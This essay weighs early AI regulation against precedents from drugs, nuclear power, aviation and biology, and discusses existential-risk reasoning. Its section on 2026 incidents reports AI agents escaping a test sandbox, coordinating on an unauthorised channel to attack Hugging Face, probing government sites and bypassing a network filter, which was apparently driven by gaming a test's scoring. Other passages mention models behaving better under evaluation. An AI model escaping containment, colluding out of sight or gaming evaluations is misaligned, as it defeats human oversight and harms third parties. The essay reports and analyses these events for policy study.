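Proof that a class of technology is dangerous doesn't have to come from accidents. The United States required licences for civilian nuclear reactors in 1954, before it had any commercial ones, because physicists already knew what radiation did to people and how a reactor could release it. The US National Institutes of Health restricted research on recombinant DNA in 1976, although nobody had shown that it had made anyone ill, and relaxed the restrictions as evidence of safety accumulated. Both are better precedents for early AI rules than fire exits are. The nuclear case also sets a demanding standard of proof, because physicists understood fission better than anyone understands how an AI model produces its behaviour.

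The answer also depends on which technologies AI is classed with. There is abundant evidence that aircraft and drugs kill people when their makers are careless, whereas software has a long record of success with few rules. Ball accepts that few rules were right for computers and the internet, but thinks AI is different. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, points out that electricity and teenage drivers are risky too, and that the harder question is what the risk attaches to. A chatbot that writes advertisements and an agent that can break into a bank may run on the same model, but evidence about the agent doesn't justify every rule one might impose on the chatbot.

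### The burden of proof

Before 1938 the burden of proof lay with the American government, which had to find something wrong with a drug already on sale. The 1938 Act moved the burden to the company, but if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the drug could go on sale by default. The 1962 amendments reversed that default, so a drug stayed off the market if the FDA did nothing. A legislature can thus put the burden on companies and still let most untested products through.

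AI proposals differ in the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block a model, and developers could release one if the evaluator missed a deadline. Suppose developers submit twelve models in a year and the agency has time to examine only eight, chosen at random. If exactly one of the twelve is dangerous, it has a one-in-three chance of reaching the public unexamined. The 1962 default would eliminate that chance, but at least three harmless models would wait because the agency was short of staff. Hiring more evaluators would reduce both errors and make the choice of default matter much less.

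There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows more about its model than anyone else, can afford the tests, and profits from the release. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a law that required such proof would amount to a ban. The FDA avoids this problem by asking whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, and it accepts drugs with severe side effects if the disease is worse. An AI law would need a similar standard.

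In June 2026, a US executive order set up an assessment programme for the most advanced AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the programme as formally voluntary. According to Ball's essay *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional, the administration then revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI limited GPT 5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request. Ball called this licensing in all but name, and complained that nobody, including the officials, knew what a company had to do to get approval. In July the White House's outgoing AI adviser nevertheless ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026)).

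The episode is stronger evidence against discretionary approval than against an approval law. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes FDA-style approval for AI, concedes that such a process at least requires decisions on technical grounds and gives companies some predictability.

### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, and sometimes may not even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on tests. *Certified Safe* sets out how this could work for AI. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computation would first have to apply for permission, describing the model, its expected abilities and its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet, and the company would propose an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the company would receive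 a document stating the conditions under which it could release the model.

The proposal starts before training because a release permit would come too late for some dangers. Unlike a drug kept in a locked laboratory, an AI model can cause harm before it is released. A thief who copies a trained model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the model even if its developer never sells it. A company may also use a powerful model internally for months.

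*Certified Safe* acknowledges several obstacles. Companies might use models without permission, especially internally. Regulators would have to write a complete list of requirements and find experiments that reliably test each one. The amount of computation may be a poor guide to danger, so harmless models might need approval. The process could also slow American developers. Finding reliable experiments seems the most serious problem, because a permit can't show that a model is safe if the tests behind it are unreliable.

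A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a company can retrain an approved AI model, connect it to new tools or give it different instructions, and any of these may change what it can do. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval. Requiring one for every update would lead companies to delay repairs to known faults, while requiring none would let them get approval for a harmless version and add the dangerous ability later.

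Drug trials also limit the damage from a mistake by testing a drug on a few volunteers before the public takes it. Ball argues in the Hyperdimensional essay that AI safety likewise depends on large-scale experience with real users. Developers could imitate the trials by releasing a model first to a hundred companies, then to ten thousand, and watching for trouble at each stage. This would work well for faults that show up often and hurt mainly the user, but badly for the misuse of a model to make a pathogen, because the victims would not have volunteered and a single case could be catastrophic.

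Amodei's version is narrower. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A more detailed proposal from Anthropic (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It leaves open how blocking should work. One option would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. That would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but the agency could not act on a danger that it noticed but the evaluators missed.

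Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a testing body funded by the industry and backed by the government. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that passing would become compulsory once the tests had proved effective. This order is sensible because early rules could give false assurance by requiring a test that doesn't work, but it also means the strictest protection would come last.

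### Safety cases

Regulators in the nuclear industry and some other fields ask operators for a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The operator has to explain what could go wrong and why it won't, and the regulator checks the reasoning for flaws. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) expect this method to transfer to AI because it works from failure scenarios. It suits a new technology better than a fixed list of tests because the developer must explain why its tests are the right ones.

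Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer might show that the model lacks the knowledge. If the model has the knowledge, the developer must rely on safeguards. It might show that each of two filters misses 1 dangerous request in 100 and conclude that together they miss 1 in 10,000. As with the hydraulic systems, this holds only if the filters fail independently. A disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other, and an attacker will keep trying until he finds such a request, a problem that doesn't arise with metal fatigue in aircraft.

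Evidence in a safety case can also mislead, as the Comet's test cabin did. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in real use. A single wrong assumption can leave a danger out of the assessment altogether, as Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react did with the 737 MAX.

Kierans and colleagues add a warning from Japan, where they say nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster allowed "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge even when formal requirements were met. They recommend that companies document how they dealt with doubts, not just that they completed each step. Such documents may not make people honest about their doubts, but they would at least give investigators something to check afterwards.

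### Investigating failures

*Certified Safe*, published in 2024, says US commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 until then, and credits the FAA's process. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but the record is still remarkable. Approval alone can't explain it. The United States also has an independent board that investigates air crashes, publishes its findings and recommends changes, and airlines elsewhere learn from the results.

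AI has only the beginnings of a system like aviation's for reporting and investigating incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds the scope of the duty unclear. It notes that OpenAI didn't report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and hasn't said whether it reported a breach in Australia. A duty to report is also only the first step, because investigators need the power to obtain evidence, as aviation investigators do when they demand the wreckage.

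If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, which argues for halting the most advanced AI development, questions whether investigators could do much with the evidence left by an AI failure. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to a particular kind of wire near a leaking pipe. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Despite this difference, investigating AI failures could still be useful. Much of what people learned from the 737 MAX concerned Boeing's assumptions and the FAA's delegation, and an AI investigator could similarly establish who gave an agent access to the internet, which alarms went unanswered and who knew. However, a large enough failure might not leave the world a chance to learn from it.

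### Whether AI is too broad for one licensing body

Ball's main objection to an FDA for AI is that the risks of a general-purpose technology are so varied that it is hard to imagine a single licensing body understanding them all. A drug reviewer studies what a substance does to the human body, whereas an AI reviewer would have to know about computer security, virology, power grids and anything else customers might use the model for. Ball adds that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the regulator, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over such a basic technology.

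The argument about scope is convincing against a body that certifies AI as safe in general. No agency licenses electricity as such, although officials inspect wiring and regulate power stations. The argument is less convincing against Amodei's proposal, because an agency that tests for four specified risks doesn't have to judge whether a model gives good legal advice. Courts, medical regulators and others could handle such uses separately. An agency can also have a broad remit. *Certified Safe* notes that FDA-regulated products account for 20% of American consumer spending. But those products fall into familiar categories with their own specialists, and the four AI risks would still require experts whom governments find hard to hire.

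Even with a narrower scope, regulation could be misused for political ends. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If the same centre could block a model, a president might use it to punish a company he disliked. Published standards would make favouritism easier to see, and courts could review the centre's decisions, but a six-month review would do little to help a company whose model will be out of date in four months.

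Ball would have the federal government require transparency about the gravest risks and test models for threats to national security, while private organisations verify companies' safety claims. In his later essay, as SmarterX summarises it, government-certified auditors would check each developer against its own published safety framework instead of clearing models one by one. Releases would not have to queue for approval, and auditors could examine how a company behaves between releases, which they can't do by testing a single model. But a company could publish an undemanding framework and comply with it. Auditors would also have a reason to please the companies that hire them, much as the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees left Boeing checking its own work. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that no company can choose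 a lenient one.

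## Risks whose proof would come only with the disaster

Regulators of theatres, drugs and aircraft learned from disasters that left most people alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that nobody can learn about human extinction this way. People usually deal with a new hazard by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time. Extinction would leave nobody to do better, so Bostrom concludes that people must foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before the first one occurs. He expects this to be hard because our habits and institutions for handling danger developed in response to wars, epidemics and industrial accidents, which always left survivors.

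This argument applies only to total disasters. If a pandemic made with AI killed fifty million people, governments would rewrite their laws afterwards, so trial and error would still work, though with a terrible loss of life. The argument is also weaker if smaller versions of the disaster come first. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help astronomers estimate how often large ones occur, but says most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

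No court would be left to award damages after human extinction, so liability pushes companies towards preventing smaller accidents instead. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on either of two safeguards. One removes a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion in damages, and so saves it $200 million on average. The other removes a 1% chance of human extinction and saves it nothing in damages. The managers would die too, which gives them some reason to buy the second safeguard, but they would be weighing only their own lives, not everyone else's, against their profits.

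### Why survivors find a clean record

Humanity has survived natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for at least 200,000 years. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, takes this as good evidence that they are unlikely to cause extinction in any one century. He argues that the same reasoning fails for new technologies, because we have no record of surviving them.

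Even the natural record may look better than it should. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom describe a selection effect: no observers can find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to observers" and has nothing to do with the company.)

Suppose each of a hundred inhabited planets has a 50% chance of being hit by a huge asteroid over some long period, and nine in ten impacts kill everyone. Fifty planets escape an impact, five survive one, and forty-five lose all their inhabitants. Of the fifty-five planets that still have astronomers, only five, or 9%, have a great impact in their past. Astronomers who relied on these records would estimate the chance of an impact at 9% when it was really 50%. If impacts always killed everyone, no surviving planet would have one in its past, however common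 impacts were.

Survival can still be evidence that a risk is low. Someone who plays Russian roulette twenty times and lives should suspect that the gun isn't loaded, even though she could never have observed the other outcome. Philosophers still disagree about how much to discount such evidence because only survivors can observe it. Where possible, it is better to use a record that doesn't depend on anyone's survival, such as the craters on the Moon.

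With AI, the selection effect matters less than the short record. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and as far as anyone knows, none of the models behind them could have killed everyone. Their record therefore isn't evidence that more capable models would be safe. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes this point about the tests that developers run before release. No released model has caused a society-wide disaster, but he attributes this mostly to the models not yet being capable enough to seriously challenge the tests.

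### How little a clean record proves

The arithmetic of the drug trial applies to any record without failures. If a system has the same probability *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For a hundred trials, that bound is about 3%.

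Space shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss when Challenger took off on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. By the formula, the 24 flights had ruled out only failure rates above about 12% per flight.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The 24 flights completed before the accident were little help in deciding between these estimates, because a run of 24 without a loss was almost certain if the managers were right and still 79% likely if the engineers were. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

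The earlier flights had provided better evidence of the risk than the lack of crashes. On several of them, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, the same kind of seal that failed on Challenger. Managers were reassured because the damaged seals had held. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold weather would make the seals less reliable, but their managers overruled them. People who wait for a failure before they act may overlook the signs that one is coming.

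The formula understates the risk from AI because it assumes that every trial tests the same thing. NASA flew much the same shuttle each time, whereas AI developers release new models every few months and customers connect them to new tools. A billion harmless conversations with one model are strong evidence about the next conversation of the same sort, but much weaker evidence about what its successor will do with a company's passwords. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that people kept discovering new abilities in leading models for many months after release.

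Small risks also add up over many releases. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said he would accept a 2% chance that AI development as a whole ends in extinction. If developers instead accepted a 2% risk for each new model, and the risks were independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Yet there would be an 82% chance of surviving the first ten, and by then many people would be citing the clean record as proof of safety.

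### What can stand in for failure

In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that ignited the atmosphere. They couldn't find out by trying it, so they calculated. The reaction would spread only if nitrogen nuclei, fusing in the heated air, released energy faster than the air lost it as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, even if nitrogen fused as readily as possible. The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

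Bostrom counts the Trinity nuclear test as the first existential risk that humans created, although we now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. He reasons that people have to act on the probabilities as they appear at the time. Häggström quotes the physicists' report, which ends by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. He finds it disturbing that the test went ahead anyway. But the report dates from 1946, a year after the test, so the officials who approved the test must have relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

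In his 2013 paper, Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a tiny probability of disaster, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the analysis is flawed. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. American physicists made such a mistake in 1954, when they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. They expected the bomb to release about as much energy as six million tons of TNT, and it released the energy of fifteen million.

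AI researchers can't yet assess risk even as well as the Trinity physicists, who had a theory they could use to work out which quantities to compare. There is no equation for the conditions under which a model will resist its developers. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had it tested for the ability to copy itself and gather resources on its own. Häggström notes that OpenAI judged the model "probably" incapable of this and called for more research, much as the physicists had. But unlike the physicists, who could explain why ignition shouldn't happen at any temperature, OpenAI could report only that the model hadn't succeeded in the tests.

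In 1974 a group of biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, in part, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might spread cancer. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that increased with the estimated danger. These included sealed laboratories and bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 that followed the same plan.

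Biologists could then learn by trial and error, because the precautions limited the harm an error could cause. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, later regretted doing so. If the danger was never real, the episode was a false alarm, but the burden was fairly small, since the halt lasted less than a year and the Institutes began relaxing the rules in 1978 as the evidence came in.

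Asilomar is a hopeful precedent for AI only if developers can contain a model as well as biologists can contain a weakened bacterium. This is doubtful, because customers want models that can use the internet, and because a model, unlike a bacterium, might look for ways to escape containment.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to reports published in August by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in several days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In September, OpenAI disclosed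 that its agents had also probed US government websites, and that an agent in training had bypassed a network filter to question an outside chatbot.

Nobody died in these incidents. Some people call them *warning shots*, meaning limited, survivable events that show a larger danger is real, but whether the term fits depends on what caused them.

People who see the incident as a loss of control point out that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents cooperated on a large scale through a channel their developer didn't know about, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before the developer did. If a company can lose track of hundreds of agents for days, it might lose track of more capable ones for longer, and those might be much better at staying hidden. On this reading, the incident ended well mainly because the agents weren't capable enough to do serious harm.

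Others see ordinary engineering faults. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test, so it is not surprising that they hacked, and the system meant to contain them had a flaw. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Exploiting a scoring system is a familiar problem in software and is very different from seeking power. OpenAI was also able to stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. On this view, the remedy is better filters and closer monitoring.

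Both accounts can be true. Challenger's seal was an ordinary engineering fault too. But the accounts lead to different predictions. If the problem is the filters, incidents should become rarer as companies repair them, even while the models improve. If it is the agents, more capable ones should keep finding new ways out. A different filter failed in September, which fits the second prediction slightly better, but badly built filters can also fail in many places. Evaluators can get better evidence by placing successive models in the same simulated network and counting how often each one leaves it.

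Neither reading shows that AI could cause human extinction. The incidents are strong evidence that agents can do serious things their developers did not intend, and that developers may be slow to notice. That is enough to justify requiring developers to report incidents and contain agents properly during tests. The case for limiting how capable models may become also depends on the claim that the same failure would be catastrophic in a more powerful system.

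If Anyone Builds It (August 2025) doubted that a warning shot would settle whether the risk is real. It argued that a superintelligent system wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop in time, so any visible disaster would come from a weaker system, and lessons from that disaster might not carry over. Damage also needn't grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as early primates didn't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. If this is right, studying small incidents won't help much in predicting an AI disaster, though it helps astronomers with meteors.

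The same page predicts that people would respond badly even to a clear warning. Its main example is COVID-19, which many experts thought might have begun with a laboratory leak. That possibility alone seemed a good enough reason to ban the riskiest virus experiments, but no global ban followed. AI developers might likewise respond to an AI-made pandemic by saying that the world needs better AI to defend against pandemics. Events in 2026 partly contradict this prediction, because OpenAI paused much of its work and members of Congress called for new rules, though Congress hadn't passed any by early December.

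How governments respond to a shock seems to depend more on what was prepared beforehand than on the size of the shock. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The drug law of 1938 passed soon after a disaster because the bill was already in Congress. People tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready after a warning shot, so even those who would rather wait for one before regulating have a reason to draft their laws now.

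### Accidents that might prompt a ban

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne go further in *AI Survival Stories*, and suggest that humanity's survival may depend on accidents. They describe four ways in which people could survive the development of AI:

- In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
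- In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment* means that extremely powerful systems exist but have no goals that lead them to destroy us.
- *Oversight* means that such systems may have those goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of success, assuming the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance of success, the chance of destruction is about 66%. An optimist who uses this calculation has to say which of the four she is relying on.

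A ban would be hard to achieve because decision-makers would have to believe that the danger is real and outweighs the benefits, and rivals would have to stop together. An accident might help with both, because it would give everyone the same event to react to. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no small change to the system would have prevented it. AI clearly carried out the Hugging Face attack, but the attack killed nobody and seemed to have an obvious fix, so by these criteria it was unlikely to lead to a ban.

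Their historical examples are mixed. The Hindenburg fire of 1937 ended passenger airship travel, and they note that nobody has built a nuclear power plant from scratch in the United States since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But aeroplanes were already overtaking airships, and American orders for reactors had collapsed several years before the accident. Cars, by contrast, kill more than a million people a year, and no country has given them up.

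If accidents can bring about a ban, preventing them can also prevent the ban. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, so development continues until a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They accept that preventing an accident also prevents the harm it would have done, so they do not conclude that people should let every accident happen. But they want some safety work to shift from preventing accidents to *accident leveraging*, which means using the accidents that do occur to win support for a ban. They add that people who take this seriously may have reason to prefer liability to licensing, because liability prevents fewer accidents.

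In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. Those who profit from AI could dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and a very large one might come too late. If dangerous systems behave well until they are strong enough to succeed, there may be no useful accident at all. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also find it hard to use it as a convincing argument for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger over jobs lost to AI to build support for a ban, though they admit that letting those job losses happen would also harm people.

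The ethical objection seems decisive against allowing a preventable disaster. A fire chief who let a warehouse burn so that the council would pay for sprinklers would rightly go to prison. The objection does not apply to preparing to learn from accidents that happen despite everyone's efforts.

### Whether safety measures make failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, whose subtitle is *A Climb to Armageddon?*, give a more general argument against safety measures. Suppose that you are watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't save her, but it will let her climb higher before she falls, so you shouldn't give it to her. The argument about AI has the same form:

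1. A serious safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.
5. So we shouldn't adopt the safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle and ask readers who dislike the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't extend it to sterilising surgical instruments or locking front doors, because a clean scalpel doesn't develop into a more dangerous one.

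An optimist will deny that failure is certain. Suppose that without a safeguard AI is sure to fail and do 10 units of damage, while with the safeguard it may never fail but will do 100 units of damage if it does. The safeguard is then worth having only if it has a better than 90% chance of preventing failure. If the later failure would be only twice as bad as the earlier one, anything better than a 50% chance is enough. The puzzle depends heavily on how fast the damage grows and how good safety can get. Cappelen and colleagues expect the damage to grow without limit, and they doubt that safety can keep up. Their reasons are worrying but don't make failure certain. They argue that every safeguard relies on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing all harm takes precision that causing it doesn't. Even if safety usually stayed ahead, it could fall behind for a short time, and that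 might be enough for a disaster.

The argument also covers only the first failure. Suppose that the damage an AI failure can do starts at 2 units in year 1 and doubles every year, and that without safeguards AI fails in years 2, 4 and 6. Those failures do 4, 16 and 64 units of damage, 84 in all. If safeguards prevent the first two, the first failure to occur does 64 units instead of 4, but the total falls from 84 to 64. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, although this makes the first explosion bigger. They reply that the loss of the village might lead people to protect the town.

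That reply changes the argument, because the early failure now helps only if people learn from it or stop. An AI company may be back at work within a month of an accident, whereas a climber who breaks a leg stops climbing. Cappelen and colleagues themselves doubt that people would learn fast enough from a large failure to prevent the next one. If they are right, people would presumably learn even less from a small failure.

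Still, the argument is right that one kind of safety measure carries a real danger. If better safeguards persuade investors and customers to trust more powerful systems, developers will build those systems sooner, and some of the safety benefit will be lost. Someone who accepted every premise would have most reason to stop AI from becoming more powerful, not to leave it alone. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences. They also don't object to ordinary measures that reduce the damage from a failure, unless these speed up development.

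### Not knowing which rule would work

The lack of data that makes it dangerous to wait for proof also makes it hard to choose a rule. Regulators knew what to require of theatres because people had died behind doors they couldn't open. There has been no AI extinction to learn from, so nobody knows which requirement would prevent one. Restricting the release of open models might keep dangerous ones away from terrorists, but it might also keep them away from researchers who would have found their flaws. Training a model until it stops trying to leave its test environment might remove the tendency or teach the model to hide it.

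Experience also would not show whether a rule had worked. Suppose a law takes effect in 2027 and no catastrophe occurs in the next ten years. By the same formula, those years rule out only an annual risk above about 26%, a level that hardly anyone believed in. Supporters would credit the law, opponents would say the danger had been imaginary, and the record would fit both accounts. A law meant to prevent extinction can therefore stay in force for decades without anyone learning whether it does any good.

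Bostrom asks for foresight in place of trial and error, but people who foresee a danger may still not know how to prevent it. Governments can sometimes test part of a rule without waiting for a disaster. If a law relies on outside evaluators to find dangerous abilities, a government can give them models in which researchers have deliberately hidden one. Evaluators who found all of 30 hidden abilities would probably miss fewer than 10% of similar abilities. Such tests are cheap and provide real evidence, but a danger that arises by itself in training may be harder to find than one a researcher has planted, and finding it is useful only if someone acts on the result.

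## Costs of early rules that go unrecorded

A law that prevents no catastrophe can still do harm, and that harm may be hard to detect. If a rule stops a hospital from buying an AI system that would have spotted tumours, the death certificates of patients who die of those tumours will list cancer without mentioning the rule. People who oppose early regulation suspect that such losses are large, and that governments overlook them because nobody can identify the victims.

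### The seen and the unseen

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat gave the classic version of this argument in *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* (1850). A boy breaks a window, and onlookers tell his father that at least it gives the glazier some work. They see the glazier earn six francs but overlook the shoemaker, because they can't see that the father would otherwise have spent the money on new shoes. The shoemaker doesn't complain because he doesn't know he lost a sale.

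The same thing happens when officials approve products. Suppose a new drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives in its first year and a 10% chance of killing 500 people before anyone notices the problem. Approving it now saves 850 lives on average. But if it kills 500 people, newspapers will print their names and legislators will ask who approved it. If the official demands another year of trials instead, the patients who die waiting will seem to have died of their disease, and no family can tell whether the drug would have saved their relative. Even if the official cares about all the patients equally, she has a reason to wait, because the public blames her for approving a dangerous drug and rarely notices when she delays a safe one.

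This prediction doesn't always hold. Patients waiting for drugs sometimes protest, as AIDS activists did at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Companies also know which of their products a regulator has blocked. The leading AI developers can afford plenty of lobbyists, so legislators will hear about the companies' losses, though perhaps not about their future customers' losses.

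Bastiat wrote that if a country needs 100,000 soldiers to prevent an invasion, he has no objection to the expense. He objected to defending a large army on the grounds that the soldiers' spending was good for trade. By his standard, a safety rule can be well worth adopting, but its supporters have to count the losses it causes.

### Drugs that came late

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate how many new drugs were lost to the 1962 amendments, which made American companies prove that their drugs worked. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Other things might have caused the drop, so Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962, mainly on the size of the drug market, to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law.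 He predicted about 41 a year, and concluded that the amendments caused the whole decline.

Losing most of the new drugs would do little harm if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated advertising had been selling useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen once doctors had tried them, but sales generally held up. He estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from the missing drugs and paid about $50 million more because older drugs faced less competition, but saved less than $75 million a year by not buying drugs that didn't work. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on their drug spending.

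Peltzman's explanation of the decline is open to doubt. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. He attributed this earlier fall to market conditions and expected a recovery, but he based that prediction on only fifteen years of data. Chemists may have run out of easy discoveries, or the thalidomide scandal may have made companies more careful regardless of the law.

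Sales are also a poor test of whether a drug works. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and be pleased with the results. That is why researchers run controlled trials. After the FDA had experts review the drugs it had allowed on the market before 1962, it classed about 30% of some 3,400 products as ineffective. Peltzman, using the American Medical Association's evaluations, put only 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 in his worst category. Part of the gap is because he left out new combinations of existing drugs, which far outnumbered new chemicals and drew more criticism from the Association. He therefore probably underestimated how much money the amendments saved.

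The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell avoided some of these problems by comparing the United States with Britain. His figures, as cited by Peltzman, show that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide shortage of discoveries can't explain that change, because it would have affected both countries. The comparison is good evidence for a *drug lag*, meaning that drugs reached American patients later than they reached patients elsewhere. By 1976, according to the Cato Institute, developing a drug took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

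But a drug lag can also protect people. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. In the mid-1970s its maker withdrew it from general use after it blinded some patients. In 1981 the FDA approved a related drug, timolol, to prevent deaths after heart attacks, and supporters also expected it to save thousands of lives a year. The delay protected Americans from a dangerous drug, but it probably also led to deaths that a safer drug of the same type would have prevented.

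The speed of vaccine approval in 2020 made the harm from waiting unusually easy to see. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later paper, finds that accelerated approval brought unprecedented net benefits. The companies still tested the main vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers, but they saved time by running stages in parallel and by manufacturing doses before they had the results. This suggests that some of the delay in drug approval comes from how regulators and companies organise the work, and that they could reduce it without giving up the trials.

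### How strict a drug regulator should be

If officials worry too much about one of the two errors, one might try to calculate the right balance between them. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, do this for drug trials. Regulators normally set the bar so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of looking effective by luck, whether it is for a fatal cancer or a mild complaint. A higher bar keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more that work.

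The method assigns a cost to each error, based on how much harm the disease does and how bad a drug's side effects might be. It then finds the size of trial and the threshold that give the lowest expected cost. In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) report these results:

| Disease | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
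| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |
| *Usual standard for all diseases* | *2.5%* |

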